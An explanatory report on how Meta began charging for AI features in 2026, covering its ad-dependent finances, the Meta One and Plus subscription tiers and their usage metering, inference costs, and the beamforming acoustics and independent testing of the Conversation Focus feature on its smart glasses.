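# How Meta began charging for advanced AI features

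## What Meta sold before it charged for AI

In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began selling monthly plans that give people more use of its AI. Around 1 July it confirmed that its $19.99 plan, Meta One Premium, would also cover its AI glasses. In its *AI glasses release notes* (2026), Meta offered subscribers premium device support and more use of Conversation Focus, a feature that amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is facing. The offer came with a monthly limit on that feature, which drew wide criticism. Meta paused the limit later in July, as Android Authority reported in *Meta hits pause on controversial smart glasses subscription plans* (2026).

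### The advertising business

Nearly all of Meta's paying customers are advertisers. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025, of which $196.18 billion, or 97.6%, came from advertising. The apps earned another $2.58 billion from other sources. Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses and Meta's virtual-reality headsets, had revenue of $2.21 billion and an operating loss of $19.19 billion. The apps' operating profit of $102.47 billion was more than five times that loss.

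According to its accounts, Meta's advertising revenue grew about 22% in 2025, because it showed 12% more ads and charged an average of 9% more for each (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). An average of 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in December 2025, so advertising brought in roughly $55 per daily user over the year, or a bit under $5 a month, though the amount varied widely between countries. This money came from advertisers, and people could use the apps without paying.

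On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, named two things that drive revenue: how engaging the apps are, and how effectively Meta makes money from that engagement. A free assistant can help with the first without earning anything itself. Someone who asks for a restaurant inside WhatsApp stays in the app instead of going to a rival's chatbot. Some answers also lead people to the parts of Meta that make money. The assistant's shopping mode, for instance, can search listings on Facebook Marketplace and show posts from brands and creators. In April 2026, Constellation Research similarly reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark model, aims to get back into LLM race* (2026) that, for the time being, Meta earned money from its AI through better experiences and advertising.

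Meta also uses language models behind the scenes. By July 2026, a model was identifying the topic and tone of every public Instagram post in Reels and the main feed, and other models were helping to choose which ads to show. A good part of the spending on AI could therefore pay for itself even if nobody bought a subscription. The assistant's contribution is harder to estimate. Meta reports gains in ad clicks and time spent that it attributes to better ranking, but its accounts don't show what free chats with Meta AI are worth.

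### Meta AI and the Muse models

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, has its own app and website. It is also built into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, where it appears in search bars, group chats and posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that more than a billion people used it each month, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. In July 2026 he said that the number of daily users had risen 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant that spring, and that people used it most on WhatsApp. Neither figure gives the number of daily users, and many of the billion monthly users may have tried it only once, from a search bar.

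The rebuilt assistant runs on Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 as the first of its Muse family of models. Muse Spark takes in text, images and speech. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "small and fast by design", which suits a model that has to answer a very large number of people for free. Users can pick Instant mode for quick replies or Thinking mode for harder questions. A third mode, Contemplating, runs several copies of the model on a problem at the same time. All of this was free at launch in the Meta AI app and on the website, though Contemplating was to arrive gradually.

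In the weeks before the July call, Meta added an improved Muse Spark 1.1 and an image generator, Muse Image, to the Muse family, and Zuckerberg also mentioned a video generator, Muse Video. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced two larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as the company's most capable.

Meta also uses the name Muse for a personal agent, a program that carries out tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms, where a chatbot would only give advice. Meta launched the agent in the United States on 8 September (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Each user's agent runs on a virtual machine, in effect a private computer inside a data center. By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026).

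### The glasses

Meta's AI glasses look like ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, with a camera, microphones and small speakers in the frame. The wearer can take photos, make calls, listen to music, or ask Meta AI about whatever is in view. Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group behind Ray-Ban and Oakley. Their first product, Ray-Ban Stories in 2021, recorded photos and video but had no AI. EssilorLuxottica sold seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, against about two million in 2023 and 2024 combined, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches its own smart glasses brand at $299*.

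Until the summer of 2026, buyers of Meta's glasses chose between two borrowed brands, Ray-Ban and Oakley. The second generation of Ray-Ban Meta, announced in September 2025, started at $359 by June 2026. Oakley Meta glasses, a sportier line, went on sale in 2025 from $399, with a limited edition at $499, as MacRumors reported in *Oakley Meta Glasses Announced With Longer Battery Life, Improved Cameras, and More* (2025). Meta also sells Meta Ray-Ban Display, which puts a small screen in front of the wearer's eye and comes with a wristband that detects finger movements.

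On 23 June 2026 Meta added a cheaper line of glasses under its own name. Meta Glasses cost $299 and went on sale in 17 countries that day, iClarified reported in *Meta Launches $299 'Meta Glasses' Powered by Muse Spark AI* (2026). A version designed with the celebrity Kylie Jenner costs $399. The Next Web found no real technical difference between Meta Glasses and the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which has the same 12-megapixel camera, five microphones and battery life of about eight hours. Meta Glasses are cheaper mostly because they don't carry the Ray-Ban name. They were the first of Meta's glasses to ship with Muse Spark already powering the assistant, and the older Ray-Ban and Oakley models were getting it through an update.

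Month after month, Meta added features to glasses that people already owned. Slow-motion video, calendar reminders and new languages for live translation all arrived through updates. When the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta went on sale, Meta told buyers that the glasses would "continue to get better and more capable over time", and it named Conversation Focus as an upcoming feature. Every built-in software feature was free to use before Meta One reached the glasses, as UploadVR noted in *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features*.

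### What it costs to answer a question

Training a model is a huge expense, but Meta pays it once per model. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request, costs something every time. When someone asks Meta AI a question, the phone or glasses send it to a data center, where a server computes the reply. The server uses electricity, wears out, and has less capacity for other requests while it works. That lost capacity is also a cost to Meta. Zuckerberg said on the July call that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing capacity for well above what it had paid.

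How much work a reply takes depends mainly on its length. A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that average somewhat less than an English word, and it has to run its whole calculation again for each one. A common rule of thumb puts that calculation at two arithmetic operations for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. For a model that uses N parameters to write T tokens, then:

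work ≈ 2 × N × T

Meta has not disclosed N for Muse Spark, as *Life After Llama* points out, so nobody outside can turn this into dollars. Comparing one kind of answer with another is still possible, because N cancels out. Suppose a short reply takes 150 tokens. A model that reasons first might write 6,000 tokens of working, most of which the user never reads, and then the same 150-token reply. That is 41 times the work. Now let four copies of the model each write 6,000 tokens of working side by side, which is roughly the idea of Contemplating mode, and the figure is 161 times, even though the user waits about as long as before. (These token counts are made up for illustration. Real ones vary enormously with the question.)

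In its technical post on the model, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta writes that offering reasoning to billions of people requires "efficient use of reasoning tokens", and says it penalized the model during training for thinking too long. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens, then began writing longer solutions again, with better results. The penalty therefore lowers the cost of a given level of quality, but a hard question still costs more to answer than an easy one.

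Video is expensive for a different reason, which is that there is much more to produce than in a paragraph of text. Five seconds at 24 frames a second is 120 images. At a modest resolution of 1280 by 720 pixels, that is about 110 million pixels, which have to be consistent from frame to frame. Video generators reduce the work a lot by using a compressed version of the clip. But most of them start from random noise and clean up the entire clip in repeated passes, often dozens, so the work grows with the clip's length, its resolution and the number of passes. If a company gives everyone unlimited video, a small number of enthusiasts can account for a large share of the cost. This is the usual reason for giving everyone a limited amount for free and charging those who want a lot.

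An on-device feature avoids all of this. It runs on chips in the user's glasses or phone, which the buyer has already paid for, and draws power from the device's battery. Call captions on Meta Ray-Ban Display work this way, according to Meta's release notes, which give privacy as the reason. Meta still has to pay engineers to build and maintain such a feature, and it may have to answer support calls about it, but those costs hardly change with how long people use it, so an extra hour of use costs Meta essentially nothing.

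Conversation Focus belongs in this group. Android Central reported in *Meta paywalls an offline smart glasses feature you’ve already paid for* that it runs entirely on the glasses and works offline. Companies usually ration AI because of server costs, so Meta would need some other reason to limit the hours of use.

### Earlier subscriptions

Before Meta One, Meta already sold its users a monthly subscription called Meta Verified, which launched in 2023. Subscribers, who can be people or businesses, get a verification badge once Meta has checked their identity, along with protection against impostors and access to customer support. It suits people who make a living from their accounts, such as creators and shop owners, because they can lose money if someone impersonates them or they get locked out. At launch, the subscription included no AI allowance.

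The other subscription removes advertising. Meta has offered it for Facebook and Instagram in the European Union since November 2023, and it brought a similar offer to the United Kingdom in 2025. The law was the main reason. European rules restrict how companies may use personal data for advertising unless people freely agree to it, and Meta argued that anyone who could pay but chose the free version had agreed. European regulators disputed that, and Meta added a third choice called Less Personalized Ads, a free version whose ads use less personal data. In January 2026, Meta said it had settled further changes to this version with the European Commission.

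Ad-free subscribers pay to remove ads, and Meta gives up the advertising money it would have earned from them. Meta One instead sells extra app features and more use of AI. Meta counts subscriptions in its apps' "other revenue", along with the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp. All of this other revenue made up 1.3% of the company's revenue in 2025.

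## January to June 2026, the first paid AI plans

Meta first confirmed on 26 January 2026 that it would test new paid plans for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. It told the news site TechCrunch but issued no press release, according to VICE's *Would You Pay to Use Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp?* (2026). Meta gave no prices and no date more specific than "in the coming months". Each app would have its own subscription, separate from Meta Verified, and the basic apps would stay free.

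Some of this was already known. Four days earlier Alessandro Paluzzi, who has a reputation for leaking unreleased app features, had posted that Instagram was working on a paid plan. It would let people make unlimited audience lists and look at someone's story without showing up as a viewer. (Stories are posts that normally disappear after 24 hours.)

In its January statement, Meta also said it wanted to charge for extra use of Vibes, its AI video generator, and to build Manus into the plans, according to BBC's *Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp to trial premium subscription*. Meta had bought Manus, which makes AI agents, in December 2025 for a reported $2 billion. A spokesperson said that subscribers would be able to "unlock more productivity and creativity" and that Meta would gather feedback before a wider release, Sharecast News (2026) reported.

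Meta had tested paid limits before. In 2025 Facebook told some users in the UK and the US that they would need a subscription to share more than a certain number of links in their posts. The company called this a limited test to find out whether people valued being able to post more links.

### The spring trials

Instagram Plus came first, on 30 March, in Mexico, Japan and the Philippines. It cost about $2 a month, according to Arab News' *Meta says testing subscription tier for Instagram* (2026). Subscribers could keep a story up for 48 hours, see how often people rewatched it, and view other people's stories without being seen, much as Paluzzi had predicted.

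WhatsApp Plus followed in April for a small fraction of users of a test version of the Android app. The Next Web's *WhatsApp is testing a paid subscription at EUR 2.49 per month* (2026) describes 18 chat themes, 14 app icons, 10 ringtones, animated stickers and room for 20 pinned chats instead of three. The first month was free. After that, the subscription cost €2.49 a month in Europe, about $1.60 in Mexico and about $0.82 in Pakistan.

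Neither WhatsApp Plus nor Instagram Plus included AI features; Instagram Plus offered tools for stories. Meta could learn from the trials what people in different countries would pay for small extras, but little about whether anyone would pay for a chatbot. The Next Web saw the trials as groundwork because, once Meta had a working system for selling subscriptions, it could add AI features to the paid plans without changing the free apps.

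### Gleit's announcement of 27 May

On 27 May, Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced in an Instagram video that the three single-app Plus plans would go on sale worldwide over the following weeks. Meta would also start testing two plans with more AI in June, under a new brand, Meta One. The prices below are for the US.

| Plan | Price a month | What it offered | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
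| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Extra features in Instagram | Worldwide, in stages |
| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Extra features in Facebook | Worldwide, in stages |
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Extra features in WhatsApp | Worldwide, in stages |
| Meta One Core, then called Meta One Plus | $7.99 | More AI use, and all three single-app plans | Test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | The same, with a larger AI allowance | Test in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia |

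The original names were confusing because Meta One Plus was a separate product that included Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus. Meta later renamed it Meta One Core. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* that Meta also tested two plans for creators and businesses, Essential at $14.99 and Advanced at $49.99, in other countries, including Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

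Instagram Plus had 11 extras by the time it went on general sale. Most of them, such as a custom font for the profile or an animated heart, cost Meta almost nothing each time someone uses them, so it could include them for a flat fee. One exception is Story Spotlight, which subscribers can use once a week to put their story at the front of their followers' queue. Social Media Today pointed out that Instagram can't put everybody first if lots of people pay for this.

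Core looked like a good deal even to someone with little interest in AI. The three single-app plans cost $10.97 separately, and Core included all of them for $7.99. Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus alone cost $7.98, so one more cent added WhatsApp Plus and an AI allowance. Some people would surely buy Core for the app features, so it is a poor measure of demand for AI. Premium is a better measure because, in the test, the extra $12 a month over Core bought more AI use and nothing else that Meta had announced.

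Premium cost $19.99, about as much as ChatGPT Plus and Google AI Pro, the standard paid plans from OpenAI and Google. The test was small, since Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia together have fewer than 40 million people. Incomes in Singapore are many times those in the other two, so Meta could compare very different groups of customers. None of the three is in the European Union, and Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* noted that Meta planned to start some of its Meta One tests outside the EU.

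### Meta One does not remove ads

Some reports of the announcement got an important point wrong. Miller (2026), for example, wrote in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience* that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads, starting at $7.99 a month.

Meta doesn't list ad removal among the benefits of any Meta One plan, though its published list is detailed enough to include the number of clickable links a business can put in its posts. Meta's separate description of Core and Instagram's description of Instagram Plus don't mention it either. Android Authority's *Meta now lets you pay for the pleasure of using Facebook* noted from the start that none of the new subscriptions seemed to remove ads.

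The mistake probably came from confusing Meta One with the ad-free subscription for Facebook and Instagram that Meta already sold in Europe. In the UK, that subscription costs £2.99 a month on the web, or £3.99 through the iPhone and Android apps, for a person's first account, according to Meta's *Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK* (2025). WhatsApp would have little to offer in such a plan because its chats have no ads.

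### How Meta metered the AI

Meta AI stayed free, but people who used certain features heavily would run into a limit. Meta explained the rules on a help page during the test. Two kinds of use counted:

- generating and editing images and videos with Meta's more advanced models
- using Thinking mode, which was available only in the Meta AI app and on its website

Quick replies in Instant mode, which cost Meta far less to produce, were not on the list.

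People without a subscription had a daily usage limit. When they reached it, they could subscribe or wait for it to refresh. Subscribers got an allowance for each monthly billing cycle, counted from the date they signed up. They could use it at any pace, but once it was gone, they had to wait for the next cycle.

Meta did not say whether subscribers who used up their paid allowance could go back to the free daily limit until the allowance renewed. If they couldn't, someone who used it up in the first week would have less access to these features for the next three weeks than someone who had never paid.

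A person's linked profiles also shared one allowance. Meta lets people link their Facebook, Instagram and other profiles in a settings area called Accounts Center, so opening a second Instagram account and linking it didn't provide more videos. Subscribers couldn't sell unused allowance or give it away, and it had no cash value. Any allowance left at the end of a billing cycle expired.

Subscriptions renewed automatically. Apple or Google collected payment from people who subscribed through their app stores. Meta advised people to cancel at least 24 hours before the end of the billing cycle to avoid another charge, and warned that deleting the app or signing out would not cancel a subscription. After canceling, people could use their remaining allowance until the cycle ended, when any unused portion expired.

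Reports differed on what Premium added. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* said it added more complex models, such as a deep-thinking mode. MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business* reported that the two plans had the same basic features and that Premium relied more on Thinking mode. Meta's rules are closer to MediaPost's account, since they gave subscribers to either plan more access to Thinking mode than free users had, with a larger allowance on Premium. After renaming the cheaper plan Core, Meta no longer mentioned Thinking mode in its description of Premium and gave image and video generation as examples of what the allowance covered. In the same description, Meta warned that benefits could change.

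The help page's biggest gap was its lack of numbers. Meta said that Core included more than free use and that Premium included more than Core, but not how much more. It also didn't explain whether images, videos and reasoning shared one allowance, or how many images counted as one video. Anyone deciding whether to pay 2.5 times as much for Premium had to guess how much more they would get.

### One user, three plans

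An example makes the rules easier to follow, though the numbers have to be made up. Suppose free users can make 5 images a day, Core includes 300 per billing cycle, Premium includes 1,500, and a short video counts as 5 images. A woman in Singapore is designing invitations for her sister's wedding and wants 40 drafts to choose from. She starts on Saturday the 10th of a 30-day month.

On the free plan, she reaches the daily limit after making 5 drafts on Saturday. She can still chat with Meta AI, but she has to wait until Sunday to make more images. She finishes the 40 drafts on the 17th. Over the full month she could make 150 images, but only if she made 5 every day. A daily limit suits occasional use but is annoying for anyone with a project to finish.

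If she subscribes to Core, she can make all 40 on Saturday afternoon and have 260 left. She then makes 20 short videos for the wedding party, which count as 100 images, and another 160 pictures, which uses up her allowance by the end of the 21st. Her next allowance arrives on the 10th of the following month, so she waits 18 days unless she moves up to Premium. Her dog's Instagram account doesn't help because it is linked to the same Accounts Center. Even so, she has done in 12 days what would have taken her 60 days for free.

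On Premium she could keep making 25 images a day and would use 750 by the end of the cycle, half of what she paid for. The other 750 would expire on the 10th. She would have paid $12 more than on Core for 450 additional images, and whether that was worth it depends on whether she needed them after finishing the wedding invitations. If she cancels on the 25th, she keeps her remaining allowance until the cycle ends and then goes back to 5 images a day.

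Different numbers would change the dates, but paying would still remove the daily wait and could still replace it with a much longer one at the end of the month. Unused allowance doesn't roll over, so people who use AI a lot in one month and hardly at all in the next lose most of what they pay for in the quiet months. Because Meta gave no figures, the practical way to choose a plan was to subscribe to Core and see whether the allowance ran out.

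### Why Meta wanted subscriptions, and what analysts expected

Gleit presented the plans as a way to give keen users more. She said in the video that the single-app plans would help people "express and connect", according to Marketing-Interactive's *Meta launches paid subscriptions across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*. Meta One was for people who wanted to "unlock more from our apps and AI glasses". She expected Meta One to become "the one place that brings our subscriptions together", according to Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp*, and called the launch "just the beginning".

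Most outside observers focused on Meta's finances. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta had promised to spend more than $100 billion in a year, mostly on AI, and had to convince investors that earnings wouldn't suffer while they waited for a return. Meta's shares rose more than 3% on the day of the announcement.

Both explanations can be true. Inference costs give Meta another reason to charge for AI, though not for chat themes. A subscription brings in money from the heaviest users, and the free limit caps what everyone else can use. Even if hardly anyone subscribed, the limit would save Meta some computing power.

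Few people expected the plans to earn much. Sherwood News argued that a few dollars a month from the most active users wouldn't offset Meta's capital expenditure, forecast at up to $145 billion for 2026, and that Meta needed to sell to businesses. In a June passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?*, CNBC wrote that Meta's earlier attempts to earn money outside advertising hadn't worked.

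Estimates of how many people would subscribe came mostly from other companies' experience. Social Media Today guessed that about 2% of Instagram's users might be interested in Instagram Plus. By its figures, roughly 4.5% of YouTube's users pay for YouTube Premium, about 2.6% of Snapchat's pay for Snapchat+, and fewer than 1% of X's pay for X Premium. Snap, Snapchat's owner, had reported more than 25 million subscribers and was on course to make $1 billion a year from them. A small share of a very large audience can therefore bring in substantial income, although $1 billion is about half a percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

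Revenue depends as much on price as on the number of subscribers. The Next Web calculated that if 1% of WhatsApp's 3.3 billion users paid, those 33 million people would bring in roughly $1 billion a year at the European trial price, but less than $325 million at the Pakistani price. The European figure is too optimistic for the app as a whole because WhatsApp has huge numbers of users in countries where Meta would have to charge lower prices.

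These estimates are for the single-app plans, and applying them to the AI plans is risky. An AI plan brings in more per subscriber but also costs more to provide, especially because the most likely buyers intend to use it heavily. People who only want quick answers also have little reason to subscribe, since the free assistant is enough for them.

Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, said that Meta eventually intended to sell access to AI agents that could carry out complex tasks for people and businesses. That was close to the plan for Manus in January, and it gives people a more practical reason to pay. An agent that books a trip saves its user an evening's work, while a larger allowance of AI pictures mostly appeals to people who already make a lot of them. Agents are also expensive to run, because they call the model many times during a single task. In May, selling agents was still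 a plan, and the subscriptions available offered more images, more video and longer reasoning.

Gleit said in May that Meta would add more benefits for owners of its AI glasses in the coming weeks, Tolomia reported. Meta added the first of these to Premium around 1 July.

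## How Conversation Focus amplifies a voice

Meta demonstrated the idea behind Conversation Focus more than five years before releasing it on its glasses, and the released version lacks an important part of the original plan.

### From "perceptual superpowers" to early access

In September 2020, Facebook (now Meta) published a tour of its audio laboratory in Redmond, Washington. A team led by Ravish Mehra was working on what it called "perceptual superpowers", which meant turning up the person you are talking to and turning down everything else. In one demonstration, a visitor wearing headphones and an eye tracker sat in a mock restaurant. The researcher opposite stayed easy to hear as the noise rose, and when the visitor looked at a television in the corner, the commercial got louder. In another, Vladimir Tourbabin made a phone call from a room where two loudspeakers were playing music at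 full volume. He wore 3D-printed glasses fitted with microphones, and once he switched on the processing, the person at the other end could hear him clearly.

The laboratory was also developing earpieces with active noise cancellation, which plays an inverted copy of incoming sound to cancel some of it. The team planned to pair them with the glasses, whose microphones would pick out the voice while the earpieces reduced background noise. Facebook had recently hired Thomas Lunner, whose research led to the first digital hearing aid in 1995. But that October, Facebook (2020) wrote that it expected augmented-reality devices to supplement hearing aids, not replace them.

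Zuckerberg announced Conversation Focus on 17 September 2025 at Connect, Meta's annual conference. He said wearers would be able to "turn up the volume of friends or whoever you're talking to" in a noisy restaurant, according to the hearing-device site HearingTracker. He promised it as a software update for existing Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which already had the microphones and speakers it needed.

Sources disagree on whether early access to Conversation Focus began in December 2025 or January 2026. Meta (2025) announced a rollout that day in December to members of its Early Access Program in the US and Canada who owned Ray-Ban Meta or Oakley Meta HSTN glasses, but left the feature out of that month's release notes. On 9 January, Android Authority's *Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses can now single out a voice* (2026) reported that a waitlist had been open since December and that the feature was now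 reaching people on it. So owners began to get the feature around 9 January 2026, after Meta opened sign-up in December.

At the end of June, Meta began extending Conversation Focus to 21 countries, in the same update that brought Meta One to the glasses. But by late July, Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* again described it as an early-access feature for the US and Canada. The feature also didn't work on the cheaper Meta Glasses, despite their similar hardware.

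### From the microphones to the ear

Wearers start Conversation Focus by voice, in the phone app or with the touchpad on the frame. Meta has published only an outline of how the feature then works. In *AI Glasses v21 Software Update*, Jaloza names beamforming, "real-time spatial processing" and the open-ear speakers.

The five microphones on the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta pick up sound from the whole room, and each sound reaches them at slightly different times. Beamforming combines their signals so that sound from one direction adds up while sound from other directions partly cancels. Conversation Focus favors sound from the direction the wearer is facing.

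Meta doesn't explain the spatial processing. Normally a voice from one side reaches the nearer ear slightly earlier and louder, and the brain uses those differences to locate it. The processing probably preserves or recreates them, so the amplified voice seems to come from the person talking. Small speakers in the arms of the glasses then play the voice just above the ears. Meta says it sounds "slightly brighter", which means stronger high frequencies, which carry much of the information in consonants. The ordinary sound of the room still enters the ear.

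The wearer can choose the Standard or Boosted setting and adjust the level by swiping the frame. Conversation Focus pauses when a phone call or video recording needs the microphones. A call needs the wearer's own voice, so the beam must point elsewhere. *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition on Smart Glasses* (2025), which includes work from a Meta internship, describes a beamformer aimed at the wearer's mouth for this kind of purpose.

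Meta recommends staying within six feet of the other person. Outdoors, a voice loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, while the background stays much the same, so at twelve feet the microphones have far less to work with. (Indoors the loss is smaller because of reflections, but those blur the speech.)

### The simplest beamformer

The simplest way to build a beamformer is to average two microphones. What follows is an illustration and not Meta's published design.

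Put one microphone on each side of the frame, a distance d apart. A voice from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment, so the average is the voice itself. A voice from an angle θ to the side has to travel an extra d sin θ to the farther microphone. At the speed of sound, c, that takes τ = d sin θ / c. Averaging a tone of frequency f with a copy of itself that is late by τ multiplies its strength by:

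gain = |cos(πfτ)| = |cos(πfd sin θ / c)|

Suppose d is 0.14 meters, about the width of a pair of glasses, and c is 343 meters per second. For sound from straight ahead, sin θ is zero and the gain is 1 at every frequency, so the voice passes in full. For sound from directly to the side, θ is 90° and the delay is 0.41 milliseconds. That is half a cycle of a 1,225 Hz tone, so one microphone's signal peaks when the other's is at its trough, and they cancel.

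| Frequency of a sound from the side | Gain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Hz | 0.93 | 0.7 dB |
| 600 Hz | 0.72 | 2.9 dB |
| 1,225 Hz | 0 | Complete |
| 2,450 Hz | 1 | None |

Speech covers this whole range and more, so the neighbor's voice would lose some of its middle frequencies. At 300 Hz it would barely be quieter. At 2,450 Hz the delay is one full cycle, so the sound passes as if it came from the front. A voice from directly behind also reaches both microphones at the same time, so this beamformer can't separate it from the voice in front.

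Microphones placed farther forward or back on the frame can separate sound in front of the wearer from sound behind, and more microphones give the designer more signals to combine. These signals can be weighted unequally. A common adaptive method, minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR), keeps recalculating the weights to make the total output as quiet as possible while leaving sound from the chosen direction unchanged, so any reduction comes from other sounds. With five microphones, MVDR can in theory cancel up to four separate noises at each frequency, but echoes make this much harder in a real room.

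*Subspace Hybrid Beamforming for Head-worn Microphone Arrays* (Hafezi, Moore and colleagues, 2023) combines both approaches. Its system calculates several MVDR outputs, each based on a different model of the background noise, and picks the quietest. A second stage removes the chirping "musical noise" that this switching creates. On real recordings of crowded conversation, the system suppressed noise better than a fixed beamformer and scored higher on a computed measure of intelligibility. Tourbabin and Lunner co-wrote the paper, so it gives some idea of what Meta's hearing researchers were trying, though Meta hasn't said whether its glasses use the system.

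Low frequencies remain difficult because the microphones are much closer together than the sound waves are long. *HyBeam* (2025) describes a design for four microphones on a glasses frame that uses their raw signals at low frequencies and beamformers only at high ones.

The beam helps only if it points at the right person. At a dinner for six, the wearer may look down at a plate while someone to the left is talking. The 2020 demonstration used an eye tracker to account for glances, but Conversation Focus works best when the wearer looks straight at the speaker. *Towards Localizing Conversation Partners using Head Motion* (2026) proposes using the wearer's head movements to work out who belongs to the conversation. That could help in groups, where facing one person isn't enough.

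### Delay, and the noise that still gets in

The wearer hears the other person twice, first through the air and then from the speakers, after the glasses have processed the sound. If both sounds are equally loud, the beamformer calculation applies again, with the processing time as τ. The sounds cancel at frequencies of 1/(2τ) and at intervals of 1/τ above that.

Meta hasn't published the delay for Conversation Focus, but the delay for Hearing assist, a separate hearing-aid feature for its glasses, is 9.25 milliseconds, according to the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices. That delay would put the first gap at 54 Hz and another every 108 Hz throughout the range of the voice, which makes a voice sound hollow. Steve Taddei, an audiologist who tested Conversation Focus for HearingTracker, said some people would notice a slightly metallic or "phasey" sound, which he attributed to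 direct and amplified speech mixing.

Playing the amplified voice louder makes the gaps shallower. A long enough delay would make the second voice an audible echo. Sending the sound to a data center and back would take too long, which is a practical reason to run Conversation Focus on the glasses. *EasyCom* (2021), which presents a set of recordings for developing this kind of augmented-reality hearing, lists the delay and relative level of the played-back sound as design concerns.

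Open-ear speakers also can't remove what the ear hears directly. Suppose the voice and the background both arrive at 70 decibels. A perfect beamformer produces a copy of the voice with no background in it at all, and the speakers play that copy at 76. Together, the two versions of the voice come to about 77 decibels, but the background is still at 70, so the voice is only 7 decibels above it. If an earbud blocked 20 decibels of outside sound and played the same clean copy, the difference would be 26. (Real beamformers leave plenty of noise in, so both figures are far too generous.)

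Turning up the speakers can help only up to a point. They sit close to the microphones, which can pick up their sound and start a feedback whistle, and people nearby may hear the speakers too. Higher volume also adds sound to a place that may already be too loud. In 2020 the researchers hoped to protect people's hearing by quieting the noise that reaches them in restaurants that exceed 85 decibels, which an open-ear design can't do. Meta says Conversation Focus isn't for extremely loud places.

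Research on hearing aids also suggests that the earpieces Meta left out would probably have helped a good deal. *Towards Environmental Preference Based Speech Enhancement For Individualised Multi-Modal Hearing Aids* (2024) cites work by Jürgens and colleagues in which people understood speech much better when less outside sound entered the ear canal. *Active noise cancellation extends the benefit of AI speech enhancement* (2026) reports an added benefit from noise cancellation in real hearing-aid recordings.

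Leaving the ear open lets wearers hear traffic and other people, keeps pressure off the ear canal, and stops their own voices from booming inside their heads. Many people would accept less help with noise for a device they can wear comfortably all day.

### How much it helps

Taddei's test is the best independent evidence on Conversation Focus. He put second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses on an acoustic dummy head at HearAdvisor, a laboratory he co-founded, and compared them with Nuance Audio, hearing-aid glasses from EssilorLuxottica. For speech in noise, which the feature is meant to make clearer, Meta's glasses scored 1.3 out of 5 and Nuance scored 2.1. For speech in quiet, the scores were 2.6 and 4.3. Meta's overall score was 3.7, but that included high marks for music streaming and for how natural the wearer's own voice sounded.

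The test predicts performance for someone with typical age-related hearing loss, but Meta says it designed Conversation Focus for people with normal hearing, so the low scores don't rule out a useful effect for them. Taddei found the directional microphones "genuinely impressive" and recommended the glasses to people who need only a little help, though he wanted more ways to adjust the sound. Unlike hearing aids, Conversation Focus has no personal profile for amplifying the frequencies that a person hears poorly.

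The FDA cleared Hearing assist on 13 July 2026 for adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss. Users take a hearing test in an iPhone app, and the glasses then amplify sound separately for each ear. The glasses can amplify sound from all around or switch to a mode that favors sound from the front. Meta announced the feature in September and planned to launch it in the US later in the year, according to TechRadar's *‘Glasses is the ideal form factor’*. MacDonald (2026) reported in *Meta brings FDA-cleared hearing enhancement to its smart glasses* that after a free trial, it would cost $150 or come with a Meta One subscription.

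Meta tested Hearing assist on 142 people at three US sites. Some fitted the glasses themselves and others had a professional do it, and after two weeks of daily life both groups rated the benefit about equally. In a test of speech in noise, people who had fitted the glasses themselves did better with the feature than without it by an average of 4.8 decibels. This is a substantial gain, meaning they could understand as much with about three times the noise power. However, the standard deviation was 5.3 decibels, so some participants probably gained little or nothing.

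This is good evidence that glasses with open-ear speakers can help people with hearing loss. The 4.8-decibel figure does not apply to Conversation Focus, which processes sound differently and is meant for a different audience.

Apple's Hearing Aid Feature for AirPods Pro 2 is the closest comparison in earbuds. The FDA found that people who set it up themselves got amplification and speech understanding in noise comparable to what people got with a professional fitting. HearingTracker's *Samsung’s Galaxy Buds Hearing Aid Feature Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) reported in August that Samsung had FDA clearance for a similar feature.

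| | Conversation Focus | Hearing assist | Apple's Hearing Aid Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Meta's glasses | Meta's glasses | AirPods Pro 2 |
| Ear canal | Open | Open | Holds an ear tip |
| Intended users | People with normal hearing, in noise | Adults with mild to moderate loss | Adults with mild to moderate loss |
| Personal hearing profile | No | Yes | Yes |
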